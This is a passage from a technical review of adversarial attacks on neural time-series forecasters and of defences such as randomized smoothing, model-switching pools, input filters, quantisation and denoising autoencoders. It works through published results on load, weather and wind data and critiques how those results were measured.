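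Smoothing needs no retraining, but it makes forecasts slower. An ordinary DeepAR can read the window once and draw 100 paths from the resulting state, but with smoothing it has to read a different noisy window for each path. If the window is four times as long as the horizon, smoothing takes nearly five times as many recurrent steps. For a forecaster that gives a single value, running it on N noisy copies of the window takes N times the computation.

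*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 noisy copies of each input to protect models that predict where vehicles will go. On German roundabouts, an attack that could move the recorded positions by up to 0.5 metres raised the average error of Trajectron++, an LSTM-based model, from 0.12 to 5.56 metres. Adding noise of 0.25 metres to the positions reduced the error under attack to 1.61 metres, but nearly tripled the error on clean data, to 0.34 metres. Adding noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration, worked much better when the model was also trained with it, giving errors of 0.38 metres on clean data and 0.54 metres under attack. Without that training, the largest control noise almost doubled the error under attack, to 10.8 metres.

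### Attacks through other series

A forecaster that uses several related series can be attacked without changing the one it is predicting. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecasts several series together. Each test used ten series, and the attacker could change at most κ of them but could not change the target series.

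Their fixed attack perturbs all the series with repeated gradient steps, then keeps only the perturbations to the κ series with the largest total change. A random attack instead uses a small trained generator. For each series, the generator sets the probability of an attack and the distribution of the changes, so that it attacks no more than κ series on average. This makes the choice of series trainable by gradient descent.

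Liu and colleagues also use the generator to defend the forecaster. They train the two together, alternating between updates that make the generator's attacks more harmful and updates that make the forecaster more accurate under those attacks. This is a form of adversarial training in which a network learns to produce the attacks.

The table gives the weighted quantile loss, which penalises errors across the whole predicted distribution. Lower is better. The smoothed model also received noise training, so the benefit of smoothing itself is the difference between the noise-training and smoothing columns.

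| Data and attack | Series attacked | No defence | Noise-trained | Smoothed | Jointly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, fixed | 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| | 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| | 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, random | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| | 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
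| | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
| Traffic, fixed | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| | 5 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |

Changing five other series doubled the electricity loss under the fixed attack and tripled it under the random one. Smoothing added little to noise training and sometimes made the results worse. Joint training was the best defence against attacks on five or more series, but when the random attack changed one electricity series, all three defences did worse than no defence.

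The benefit of joint training also depends on the error measure. Under the fixed attack on nine electricity series, it reduced the quantile loss by 9%, from 0.828 to 0.750, but raised the average percentage error of the point forecasts from 101% to 125%. The quantile losses also varied widely, with a reported spread of about 0.4 around each. On Informer, a non-recurrent Transformer, joint training raised the mean squared error under the largest traffic attack from 1.31 to 2.18, while smoothing reduced it to 0.81.

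When Liu and colleagues raised the noise level from 10% to 30% of each reading, the smoothed model's loss under the nine-series fixed attack fell from 0.833 to 0.734, but its clean loss rose from 0.218 to 0.305.

Their guarantee limits the change in the probability that the forecasts fall below any chosen values. For d series, the change is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

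A probability can't change by more than 1, so the formula is informative only when it gives a value below 1. With ten series, σ = 0.1 and equal changes to all 96 readings of one series, this requires ε below about 0.003. The attacks in the experiments could change a reading by half the largest past value. The experiments also scaled the noise to each reading, while the theorem assumes the same noise level throughout.

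### Switching between copies of a model

A moving-target defence relies on attacks transferring poorly between models, which depends on how different the models are. The earlier attack on $2x_{10}-x_9$ pushes the last two readings in opposite directions. It moves the one-unit forecaster's forecast by only 0.004, but it moves the forecast of $1.9x_{10}-0.9x_9$, a near copy of the original target, by 0.28, as much as an attack designed for that copy.

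Morphence, which Amich and Eshete introduced in 2021, creates copies of a trained network by adding random noise to its weights. Its successor, *Morphence-2.0* (2022), retrains each copy on different data so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the others, and trains some copies on adversarial examples. It replaces all the copies after a set number of queries, so an attacker can't keep studying the same models.

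Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, adapted the idea to forecasting. MorphStrata adds noise to only one part of each copy:

$$\theta_i=\theta+m_i\odot\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here θ is the original weights, and the mask $m_i$ is 1 for the chosen part and 0 elsewhere. The experiments use only Transformers, and the parts that can be chosen include the attention layers, the input layer and the output layer. An LSTM version might alter the weights of a single gate.

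After adding the noise, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained each copy on attacked examples. For every forecast, the system picks several copies at random and averages their outputs. The comparison method adds noise to all the weights, as Morphence does, but uses a fixed pool and the same adversarial training.

The three real datasets cover weather in Jena, one customer's electricity load and household appliance use. The table gives RMSE on data scaled from 0 to 1, first at ε = 0.1 and then at ε = 0.5.

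| Data and attack | Unaltered model | Morphence-style pool | MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, FGSM | 0.073 / 0.159 | 0.046 / 0.072 | 0.108 / 0.303 |
| Weather, BIM | 0.128 / 0.434 | 0.143 / 0.143 | 0.141 / 0.141 |
| Weather, PGD | 0.128 / 0.434 | 0.095 / 0.157 | 0.099 / 0.165 |
| Load, FGSM | 0.169 / 0.298 | 0.142 / 0.159 | 0.143 / 0.150 |
| Load, BIM | 0.249 / 0.396 | 0.193 / 0.245 | 0.201 / 0.245 |
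| Load, PGD | 0.249 / 0.396 | 0.193 / 0.217 | 0.190 / 0.220 |
| Appliances, FGSM | 0.104 / 0.107 | 0.084 / 0.084 | 0.081 / 0.081 |
| Appliances, BIM | 0.306 / 3.865 | 0.078 / 0.079 | 0.078 / 0.079 |
| Appliances, PGD | 0.306 / 3.865 | 0.079 / 0.083 | 0.078 / 0.079 |

At all four FGSM budgets tested, MorphStrata's errors on the weather data were 49% to 118% higher than with no defence. Both pools also did worse than no defence on this data under BIM at ε = 0.1. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that altering one part of the network disrupts the long-range patterns it learned from the weather data. But they trained the copies for BIM and PGD from the same initial pool, and MorphStrata did about as well as the Morphence-style method against those attacks.

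The large gains elsewhere don't show that switching works, because the copies received adversarial training and the unaltered model did not. A single adversarially trained Transformer would have been a fairer comparison. On the appliance data, the pools' errors hardly change as the attack budget grows fivefold, which could mean strong protection or forecasts that barely respond to the inputs. Errors on unattacked data would help distinguish the two, but the tables omit them. It is also unclear which model supplied the gradients for the test attacks. This is a serious gap because an attacker can target the average of the whole pool.

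The attacks also have problems. The paper's version of FGSM starts from random noise of up to ε and then takes one gradient step of 0.02, whatever the budget, so at ε = 0.5 the perturbation is mostly noise. BIM and PGD produced identical errors, to five decimal places, on the unaltered weather model. PGD's random start, followed by ten steps of ε/10, should normally give a different result from BIM, so the two attacks may in effect have been the same.

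Creating and training the MorphStrata pool took between 6 and 91 times as long as training the original model. For appliances, the time rose from under two minutes to about 160 minutes when the training used BIM or PGD. Choosing which part to alter added at most 1.05% to the time for the Morphence-style pool, since adversarial training takes up most of the time. Each forecast also needs one pass through every selected copy. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure the resulting delay, and they offer no guarantee for any ε.

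## Clipping and filtering the input

The simplest forms of input sanitisation apply a fixed formula to the incoming readings before they reach the forecaster, which is left unchanged. They don't need the extra passes through the network that randomised smoothing and model pools require for every forecast, or the much longer training that adversarial training requires. The formulas come from signal processing, where engineers use them to remove faulty readings and random noise. How much of a gradient-sign perturbation they remove depends on its pattern over time.

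### Limits on values and changes

Clipping moves any reading outside a permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If a and b are the lowest and highest values in the training data,

$$\tilde{x}_t=\min\big(\max(x_t,a),b\big)$$

Clipping each reading to a fixed range stops impossible values, such as a negative wind speed, and limits the damage from an attacker who makes changes of any size. It does little against small changes. Suppose the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker adds 0.1 to each of them. Only those that started above 0.9 exceed the upper limit, so clipping removes 5% of the total change. A separate range for each hour of the day would be tighter, but it would also clip more real readings, for instance in a record heatwave, when an accurate load forecast matters most.

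A rate limit restricts the change from one step to the next:

$$\tilde{x}_t=\tilde{x}_{t-1}+\min\big(\max(x_t-\tilde{x}_{t-1},-r),r\big)$$

The limit r could be the largest one-step change in the training data. A smaller r blocks more of an attack's sudden jumps, but it also makes the filtered series slower to follow real jumps. With r = 0.05, the filtered series takes six steps to follow a jump of 0.3.

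Clipping and rate limits use only present and past readings, so neither has to wait for later data.

### Averages, medians and low-pass filters

A moving average replaces each reading with the mean of its neighbourhood, here m readings on either side:

$$\tilde{x}_t=\frac{1}{2m+1}\sum_{j=-m}^{m}x_{t+j}$$

Gaussian smoothing does the same with weights that fall off with distance:

$$\tilde{x}_t=\sum_{j=-m}^{m}g_j\,x_{t+j},\qquad g_j=\frac{e^{-j^2/2s^2}}{\sum_{i=-m}^{m}e^{-i^2/2s^2}}$$

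The width s is in time steps. Despite the similar name, this has little in common with randomised smoothing.

A median filter takes the middle value of the neighbourhood. With three points,

$$\tilde{x}_t=\mathrm{median}(x_{t-1},x_t,x_{t+1})$$

A low-pass filter keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. One version uses the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which rewrites the window as a sum of cycles of different frequencies. The filter deletes every cycle faster than a cut-off $f_c$ and converts the rest back into a series:

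$$\tilde{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(H\cdot\mathcal{F}(x)\big),\qquad H(f)=\begin{cases}1 & |f|\le f_c\\ 0 & |f|>f_c\end{cases}$$

Another version, exponential smoothing, works one reading at a time and needs only the past:

$$\tilde{x}_t=a\,x_t+(1-a)\,\tilde{x}_{t-1}$$

The moving average, the Gaussian filter and the median all use readings from after time t to smooth the reading at t. These later readings are available in the middle of the look-back window, but not for the newest reading. An engineer can wait for them, which delays an hourly forecast by one hour with a three-point filter and by three hours with a seven-point one.

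The alternative is to average only the current and past readings, but then the result lags. If load is rising by 5 MW an hour, the mean of the last three readings is always 5 MW too low.

A third option is to repeat the newest reading in place of the missing ones. With a three-point median, this leaves the newest reading unfiltered, because the median of $x_9$, $x_{10}$ and $x_{10}$ is always $x_{10}$. That reading often influences the forecast most, and it may be the only one a live attacker can change.

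The Fourier version can filter the whole window without waiting for later readings. However, it treats the window as repeating endlessly, so it distorts the newest readings when the series ends at a different level from where it began. These problems are less serious for inputs that are forecasts. A weather service delivers its wind speeds for the next eight hours together, so the filter has later values to use for nearly all of them.

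### Which perturbations a filter removes

FGSM at ε = 0.1 shifts all ten input readings to the one-unit forecaster described earlier, $h_t=0.8\,h_{t-1}+0.2\,x_t$, by 0.1 in the same direction. If every reading is 0.1 too high, so is any average or median of them. A low-pass filter also passes the offset, because a constant has zero frequency. The forecast still moves by 0.089 after filtering.

This forecaster is exponential smoothing with a = 0.2. It responds mainly to slow changes, so the most damaging perturbation is also slow. A second low-pass filter, placed before the forecaster, can't separate that perturbation from a real change in level.

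Changing the recurrent weight from 0.8 to −0.8 makes the weights on the inputs alternate in sign, so the perturbation also alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. On a constant series of 0.5, the forecaster receives 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4. A three-point mean centred on a reading of 0.6 is 0.467, so it cuts the perturbation to a third of its size and reverses its sign. The three-point median is 0.4, so it reverses the perturbation at full size. An attacker who knows about the median filter can start with the opposite signs.

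The table shows the effect of each method on a constant series of 0.5, away from the ends of the window. The last column shows how much of a real one-step peak, 0.3 above the rest of the series, remains. The rate limit starts from a clean reading.

| Method | Constant offset of 0.1 | Alternating ±0.1 | Real peak of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to the range 0 to 1 | 0.1 | ±0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rate limit of 0.05 per step | 0.1 from the second step | 0.05 and 0 in turn | 0.05 |
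| Three-point mean | 0.1 | ±0.033, reversed | 0.1, over three steps |
| Seven-point Gaussian, s = 1 | 0.1 | ±0.001 | 0.12 |
| Three-point median | 0.1 | ±0.1, reversed | 0 |
| Low-pass, cut-off at a quarter of the highest frequency | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 |

The median's effect also depends on the clean series. If the series rises by 0.1 at each step, the three-point median removes the alternating perturbation completely. If it rises by more than 0.2, the attacked readings are still in ascending order, so the median leaves them unchanged. An average has the same effect on the perturbation regardless of the clean series.

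*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which describes a system for detecting network intrusions, justifies its three-point median filter by saying that FGSM produces large, isolated spikes. FGSM usually doesn't do this to a forecaster's input, because it normally moves neighbouring readings just as far.

Averaging can give real protection to a forecaster whose weights have mixed signs. The forecaster that extends the latest trend, $2x_{10}-x_9$, moves by 0.3 under a budget of 0.1. If a three-point mean filters its inputs first, with the newest reading repeated at the end, the forecast becomes

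$$x_{10}+\frac{x_9-x_8}{3}$$

With the filter, the absolute weights add up to 5/3 instead of 3, so even an attacker who accounts for it can move the forecast by at most 0.167. But on a clean series that rises by 0.1 per step, the filter makes an otherwise exact forecast 0.067 too low.

### The peak that the median deletes

Suppose a town's load is 50 MW for several hours, jumps to 80 MW for one hour, and returns to 50 MW. The three-point median gives 50 MW throughout, removing a peak that the forecaster may need in its input to predict the same peak tomorrow. A three-point mean keeps the extra energy but spreads it out, giving 60 MW for three hours. Clipping does not change the peak as long as the training data contain a load at least as high.

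A median filter can't distinguish a real one-hour peak from a false one, since the numbers are the same. A longer filter also removes longer peaks. The five-point median, for example, removes any that last one or two steps.

The median filter's good reputation comes partly from work on images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes one entrant who placed a median filter in front of several adversarially trained classifiers and found that filtering did not harm accuracy on clean images. That result is unlikely to carry over to load data, because a photograph's subject is still recognisable without the brightest pixel, whereas the highest load of the day can determine how many generators an operator starts.

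### A low-pass filter against random noise

*LSTM-based Load Forecasting Robustness Against Noise Injection Attack in Microgrid* (Nazeri and Pisu, 2023) measures how a low-pass filter affects an LSTM that forecasts load in a microgrid, a small local power network. The LSTM reads four days of load at five-minute intervals (1,152 readings) and predicts the next five hours.

Their test, which they call an attack, adds random Gaussian noise to the input and uses no gradients. They give the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 6 dB only about four times. They left out stronger noise because they expected an anomaly detector to catch it. The table gives the MAE in megawatts.

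| Noise | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | Not reported |
| 20 dB | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| 13 dB | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| 10 dB | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| 6 dB | 0.097 | 0.073 |

The strongest noise doubled the error, and the filter removed about half of that increase. But the filter made the forecasts worse at 13 and 20 dB.

With the filter, the error barely depends on the noise. It stays between 0.069 and 0.074, roughly 50% above the clean error of 0.047. The filter itself therefore probably causes most of the remaining increase, and the error on filtered clean data may well be close to 0.07. Nazeri and Pisu don't mention retraining the LSTM on filtered data, which might have reduced this error.

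The filter harms the forecasts so much because its cut-off is very low. At 0.000025 Hz, it removes every cycle shorter than about 11 hours. It keeps the daily and half-daily cycles, which dominate the load, but erases most of what happened in the last few hours, which matters for a five-hour forecast. A perfectly sharp filter with this cut-off would reduce the 1,152 readings to 17 numbers, namely the average load and the size and timing of eight slow cycles.

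Nazeri and Pisu tried cut-offs between 0.00002 and 0.00004 Hz and kept the one that best reconstructed the original load, averaged over all the noise levels. Even the highest cut-off removed every cycle shorter than seven hours. A search over higher cut-offs, scored by forecast error instead of reconstruction, might have found a filter that helped at every noise level.

These results are weak evidence of how well filtering works against gradient-sign attacks. Random noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, so a sharp filter that keeps 17 numbers out of 1,152 removes more than 98% of it. A gradient-sign attack can instead concentrate its power in the few slow cycles that the filter keeps. In the simplest case, the attack adds the same amount to every reading, and the filter removes none of it.

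### Filters against FGSM and BIM

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Common Adversaries* (Arora, 2025), a master's project at San José State University, provides more direct evidence. Arora trained an LSTM on weather measurements from Jena, Germany, and attacked it with FGSM and BIM at several strengths. The defences were input clipping, a median filter over time, Gaussian smoothing and feature squeezing, none of which required retraining.

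Arora reports that these defences effectively restored performance after an attack. The project also tested the whole procedure on Beijing air pollution and household appliance energy use, and the patterns of robustness were consistent.

How far this supports filtering depends on how the attacker computed the gradients. If the attacker used the LSTM alone and the filters then cleaned the attacked input, the recovery shows how well filters work against an attacker who doesn't know about them. The alternating example shows how different the outcome can be when the attacker does know.

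Feature squeezing reduces the detail in the input, usually by rounding. With b bits, data between 0 and 1 can take only $2^b$ evenly spaced values:

$$\tilde{x}_t=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x_t\big)}{2^b-1}$$

At three bits, the rounded values are about 0.143 apart. If the attacker adds 0.1 to every reading, rounding removes the change in about 30% of them and enlarges it to 0.143 in the other 70%, so the readings are still 0.1 too high on average.

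The original proposal for feature squeezing reported that squeezing alone stopped between 84% and 100% of attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested rounding and median filters on image classifiers against an attacker who knew about them.

He and colleagues fooled the classifier on every handwritten digit they tried, even with a 3-by-3 median filter applied to the input. The average change they needed, measured by its L2 norm, was 1.29, slightly less than the 1.38 they needed without a filter. Rounding pixel values to four bits gave no real protection, since the necessary change was still only 1.39. Reducing the digits to pure black and white raised it to 3.86, but load data reduced to two values would be useless for forecasting.

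### Quantised networks

Arora mainly studied quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network can run on small devices. Unlike feature squeezing, which changes the readings, quantisation changes the forecaster. Arora compared the full-precision LSTM with versions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The quantised versions lost a little accuracy on clean data, and the 4-bit version resisted the attacks better.

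There is reason to be careful with that last finding, because a rounded quantity doesn't change until its input crosses a threshold. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the input. *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* found that this makes quantised networks look more robust than they are. An attacker can avoid the problem by computing the gradients on the full-precision LSTM and sending the altered readings to the 4-bit version, though such a transfer attack may do less damage.

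*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, found that simple quantisation without adversarial training had increased robustness in some earlier studies and reduced it in others. On this evidence, an engineer who needs a 4-bit LSTM for a small device has no reason to avoid quantisation, but can't count on it as a defence.

*Evaluating and defending against adversarial attacks on LLM-generated LSTM Models* (Ghahremani, Podshyvalin and Taheri, 2026) studies LSTM forecasters designed by large language models. It examines data poisoning and adversarial perturbations, using three attacks and corresponding defences. The defences could reduce the loss of accuracy, but the forecasters remained vulnerable. This finding covers the defences as a group, so it doesn't show whether clipping or filtering helps.

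### Fast and slow perturbations in practice

The value of filtering for a given LSTM depends largely on whether the perturbations that harm it change quickly or slowly over time. Some evidence suggests that the perturbations that harm classifiers change quickly. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) attacked five types of network on 128 datasets. One of the networks, LSTM-FCN, combines an LSTM with a convolutional network.

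An attack modified to favour fast changes fooled LSTM-FCN about as often as before, in 73% of cases, but the average size of the successful changes fell from 1.15 to 0.65. Gaussian filtering significantly lowered the success rate of attacks, even though the attack computed its gradients through the filter. The protection therefore did not depend on the attacker being unaware of the filter.

The effect of filtering may depend on the forecaster. To make the wind-power LSTM of Heinrich and colleagues predict a false rise over several hours, an attacker usually had to make the wind input rise over several hours too, and a short filter would hardly change such a gradual rise.

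An engineer can test whether a moving average or other low-pass filter will help before installing it. The engineer computes the perturbation for a sample of validation windows, filters the perturbation alone, and feeds the forecaster each clean window plus its filtered perturbation. If most of the damage to the forecast remains, the filter offers little protection against that attack. If most of it disappears, the next step is to recompute the attack with the filter included, since the attacker may find a more slowly varying perturbation that does nearly as much damage. Both tests take little compute because neither requires retraining.

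Some attackers may also try to make their changes smooth, because filters are best at removing abrupt, high-frequency spikes. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, argue that momentum keeps such spikes out of an attack on an LSTM wind forecaster. But momentum accumulates gradients over the repeated steps of the attack, not over the hours of the series, so it doesn't by itself make neighbouring readings move together. They measured the size of the changes but not their smoothness. For their defence, they trained a denoising autoencoder, which learns from attacked examples what to remove.

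## Reconstructing clean inputs with a denoising autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder (DAE) is a neural network that learns how to correct windows from examples before and after an attack, whereas a fixed filter applies the same formula to every series. At forecast time, the DAE corrects every incoming window, attacked or not, and passes the result to the forecaster, whose weights are unchanged.

### Training on pairs of windows

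Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, set out the procedure for a non-recurrent network. Their network divides a mobile base station's transmit power among phones according to the phones' positions, and the attacker falsifies the positions. Applied to a forecaster, the steps are:

1. Train the forecaster in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
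2. Attack each training window $x_i$ with repeated gradient-sign steps to make an attacked copy $x_i'$.
3. Give the DAE both versions of every window, always with the clean window as the correct answer.
4. Adjust the DAE's weights to reduce its average squared error.

For n windows and a DAE written as D, the reconstruction loss is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert D(x_i')-x_i\rVert_2^2+\lVert D(x_i)-x_i\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

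Unlike in adversarial training, the forecaster doesn't change, so engineers need to compute the attacks only once.

The second term covers the clean-to-clean pairs. The operator can't tell whether a window is clean, so the DAE has to leave clean windows unchanged. Suppose every attack in the training set adds 0.1 to all the readings. Without clean pairs, the DAE could learn to subtract 0.1 from everything, which would make every clean window 0.1 too low. If the training set has equal numbers of clean and attacked windows and the DAE can't tell them apart, it minimises squared error by subtracting 0.05, which leaves both kinds wrong by 0.05. To do better, the DAE has to find signs that a window has been attacked.

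### The bottleneck and the LSTM layers

A denoising autoencoder (DAE) relies on regularities in clean data. Its encoder condenses the window of readings into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the window from that list. If the list is short enough, it can hold the usual patterns but not arbitrary changes to individual readings.

For example, suppose clean windows of ten readings always lie on a straight line, so a level and a slope describe each window. If an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.1, the best-fitting line is within 0.03 of the original at every reading. But if the attacker adds 0.1 to all ten readings, the result is another straight line, which gives the DAE no basis for changing it. A low-pass filter would also leave this constant shift in place.

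With several variables, a DAE can use one reading to correct another, which a filter on each series cannot do. For example, it can make such a correction when the wind speed has risen but the turbine's measured power has not. An attacker who changes both consistently avoids this check.

In *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting*, Min and colleagues built the DAE partly from LSTM layers so it could use the order of the readings. The encoder has 128 LSTM units followed by ordinary layers of 64 and 32 units. The decoder has 64 LSTM units followed by layers of 128 and 9 units, presumably with one output for each input variable.

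It is unclear whether this design has a bottleneck. If the encoder passes on one set of 32 numbers for the whole window, it compresses the data heavily. If it passes on 32 numbers for each hour, it produces more than the nine it received. In that case the DAE could still learn to remove attacks, because copying an attacked window gives a high loss, but compression would not contribute.

With nine inputs per hour, this DAE has about 115,000 weights and the forecaster about 26,000. The defended system is therefore more than five times the size of the forecaster alone, whereas adversarial training adds no weights.

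### Why a close reconstruction can still give a bad forecast

The reconstruction loss counts an error in any reading equally, but the forecaster doesn't. If the DAE leaves an error $r_t$ in reading t, the forecast f moves by roughly

$$\sum_t\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\,r_t$$

A forecaster that extends the latest trend predicts $2x_{10}-x_9$ from ten readings. If a DAE reconstructs the last reading 0.02 too high, the one before it 0.02 too low, and the rest perfectly, the forecast differs by 0.06 from the one made on clean inputs. If another DAE leaves an error of 0.05 in each of the first eight readings and reconstructs the last two perfectly, its mean squared error is 25 times as large, but the forecast is the same as on clean inputs.

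In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found this problem in image classifiers. They compared a DAE with a U-net, a denoiser whose extra connections carry fine detail past the bottleneck. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the average distance between the denoised and original images, under attacks computed on the classifier alone. Attack budgets are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

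| Denoiser | Distance, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Distance, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| DAE | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At ε = 4, the DAE's output was twice as far from the original as the attacked image was, but accuracy more than tripled. At ε = 16, the U-net removed over 60% of the attacked image's distance from the original, but accuracy fell slightly. Liao and colleagues found that the classifier's later layers amplified the small errors that remained.

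Their solution was to train the denoiser on the difference between the protected network's outputs for clean and denoised images. The equivalent loss for a forecaster would be

$$\lvert f(D(x'))-f(x)\rvert$$

This loss would make the DAE focus on the readings that matter to the forecast. Min and colleagues used the ordinary reconstruction loss, which does not prioritise those readings.

### Adding momentum to a gradient-sign attack

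The attack in their experiments extends the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced for images. It starts with m = 0 and takes N steps:

$$m^{(k+1)}=\mu\,m^{(k)}+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{(k)})}{\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{(k)})\rVert_1}$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(m^{(k+1)}\big)$$

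The first line divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that a step doesn't count for more just because its gradient is large. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and with μ = 0 the method is BIM.

Suppose the scaled gradient for one reading alternates between 0.10 and −0.06. BIM moves the reading up, then down, and makes no progress. With μ = 0.7, the running total is 0.10, 0.01, 0.107, then 0.015. It stays positive, so the reading rises at every step.

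Momentum also helps attacks transfer. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on one image classifier and tried them on another. BIM succeeded in 22.8% of cases, FGSM in 28.2% and MI-FGSM in 48.8%. They attribute BIM's low success rate to fitting its changes too closely to the network that supplies the gradients.

Min and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and kept those that did the most damage on the test data, which were 0.7 for white-box attacks and 1.2 for black-box attacks. When μ is above 1, old gradients gain weight with each step. At 1.2, the first gradient counts about 7,600 times as much as the last after 50 steps, so the early steps largely determine the direction.

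Their version, DC-MI-FGSM, also changes only the 60 input values with the largest gradients. They don't state the length of the look-back window, so we can't tell what share of the inputs this is. If the window were 24 hours of nine variables, it would be 28%.

### The experiment on one turbine

The data come from SDWPF, a public dataset of 134 turbines at a Chinese wind farm. Min and colleagues picked one turbine at random and averaged its ten-minute records into hourly ones. They scaled the inputs from 0 to 1 and used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. All results are averages over five runs.

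The undefended LSTM's clean MAPE was 12.02%. Under attacks that pushed the forecast down or up, it was:

| ε | White-box, down | White-box, up | Black-box, down | Black-box, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.12% | 16.38% | 13.08% | 15.03% |
| 0.05 | 20.15% | 25.93% | 17.57% | 21.30% |
| 0.10 | 32.95% | 37.67% | 28.35% | 33.73% |
| 0.15 | 42.11% | 46.24% | 37.49% | 40.94% |
| 0.20 | 48.44% | 57.91% | 43.66% | 51.63% |

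The largest upward attack raised the mean absolute error from 45 to 166 kW, but the attack budgets are large. *A Physics-Guided Graph Transformer for Short-Term SCADA-Based Multi-Turbine Wind Power Forecasting*, which uses the same dataset, gives each turbine's rating as 1.55 MW. If the recorded power runs from zero to that rating, ε = 0.2 lets the attacker change a past power reading by 310 kW. This could add up to 310 kW to the error of a forecaster that simply repeated the latest reading. The increase in the LSTM's error is therefore not surprising, and a defence has to correct large false readings.

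At ε = 0.2, DC-MI-FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD, even though it could change only a limited number of inputs and PGD could change all of them. Min and colleagues partly credit this limit, but a limit can't strengthen the best possible attack, since an attacker without one could make the same changes. Momentum may explain the difference, or the PGD attack may have been poorly tuned.

They trained four DAEs, each on attacks in one direction at one strength, and two adversarially trained forecasters, one for each direction at ε = 0.2. The clean errors were:

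| Defence | Clean MAPE |
|---|---|
| None | 12.02% |
| DAE, ε = 0.2, down | 12.46% |
| DAE, ε = 0.2, up | 12.48% |
| DAE, ε = 0.1, down | 12.44% |
| DAE, ε = 0.1, up | 12.52% |
| Adversarial training, down | 13.63% |
| Adversarial training, up | 13.70% |

The DAEs also reduced forecast error under attack more than adversarial training did, in both white-box and black-box tests. DAEs trained at ε = 0.2 did better than those trained at 0.1. Min and colleagues chart these reductions but don't list the numbers.

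Adversarial training made the forecasts worse under three weak black-box attacks: the upward attack at ε = 0.01 and the downward attacks at 0.01 and 0.05. The defended model's higher clean error is enough to explain the downward result at 0.01, where the undefended error was only 13.08%. It can't explain the downward result at 0.05, because the undefended error there was 17.57%, well above the defended model's clean error. The defended model had apparently become more sensitive to small changes, perhaps because it had trained only on large ones.

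### Did the attacker know about the DAE?

The white-box attacker in this experiment knows the forecaster, but the description of the attack doesn't mention the DAE. Sahay and colleagues call such a test "semi-white box". They exclude attackers who also know the DAE, arguing that outsiders rarely know every processing step at a base station. Min and colleagues took much of their design from Sahay and colleagues, including the symbol 2KL for the input size, which originally counted the coordinates of K phones in each of L cells. But Min and colleagues call their test white-box, which makes it sound stricter than it was. By contrast, Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, gave their attacker full knowledge of both an LSTM load forecaster and the autoencoder that detected and repaired false readings.

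Whether the attacker accounts for the DAE can change the result completely. Suppose the DAE replaces the last two readings with their average, a one-number bottleneck, and the forecaster is again $2x_{10}-x_9$. An attacker who ignores the DAE raises $x_{10}$ by 0.1 and lowers $x_9$ by 0.1. The average doesn't change, so the defence looks perfect. An attacker who computes the gradient of $f(D(x))$ instead raises both readings by 0.1, and the forecast moves by 0.1. The DAE has cut the worst-case change in the forecast from 0.3 to 0.1.

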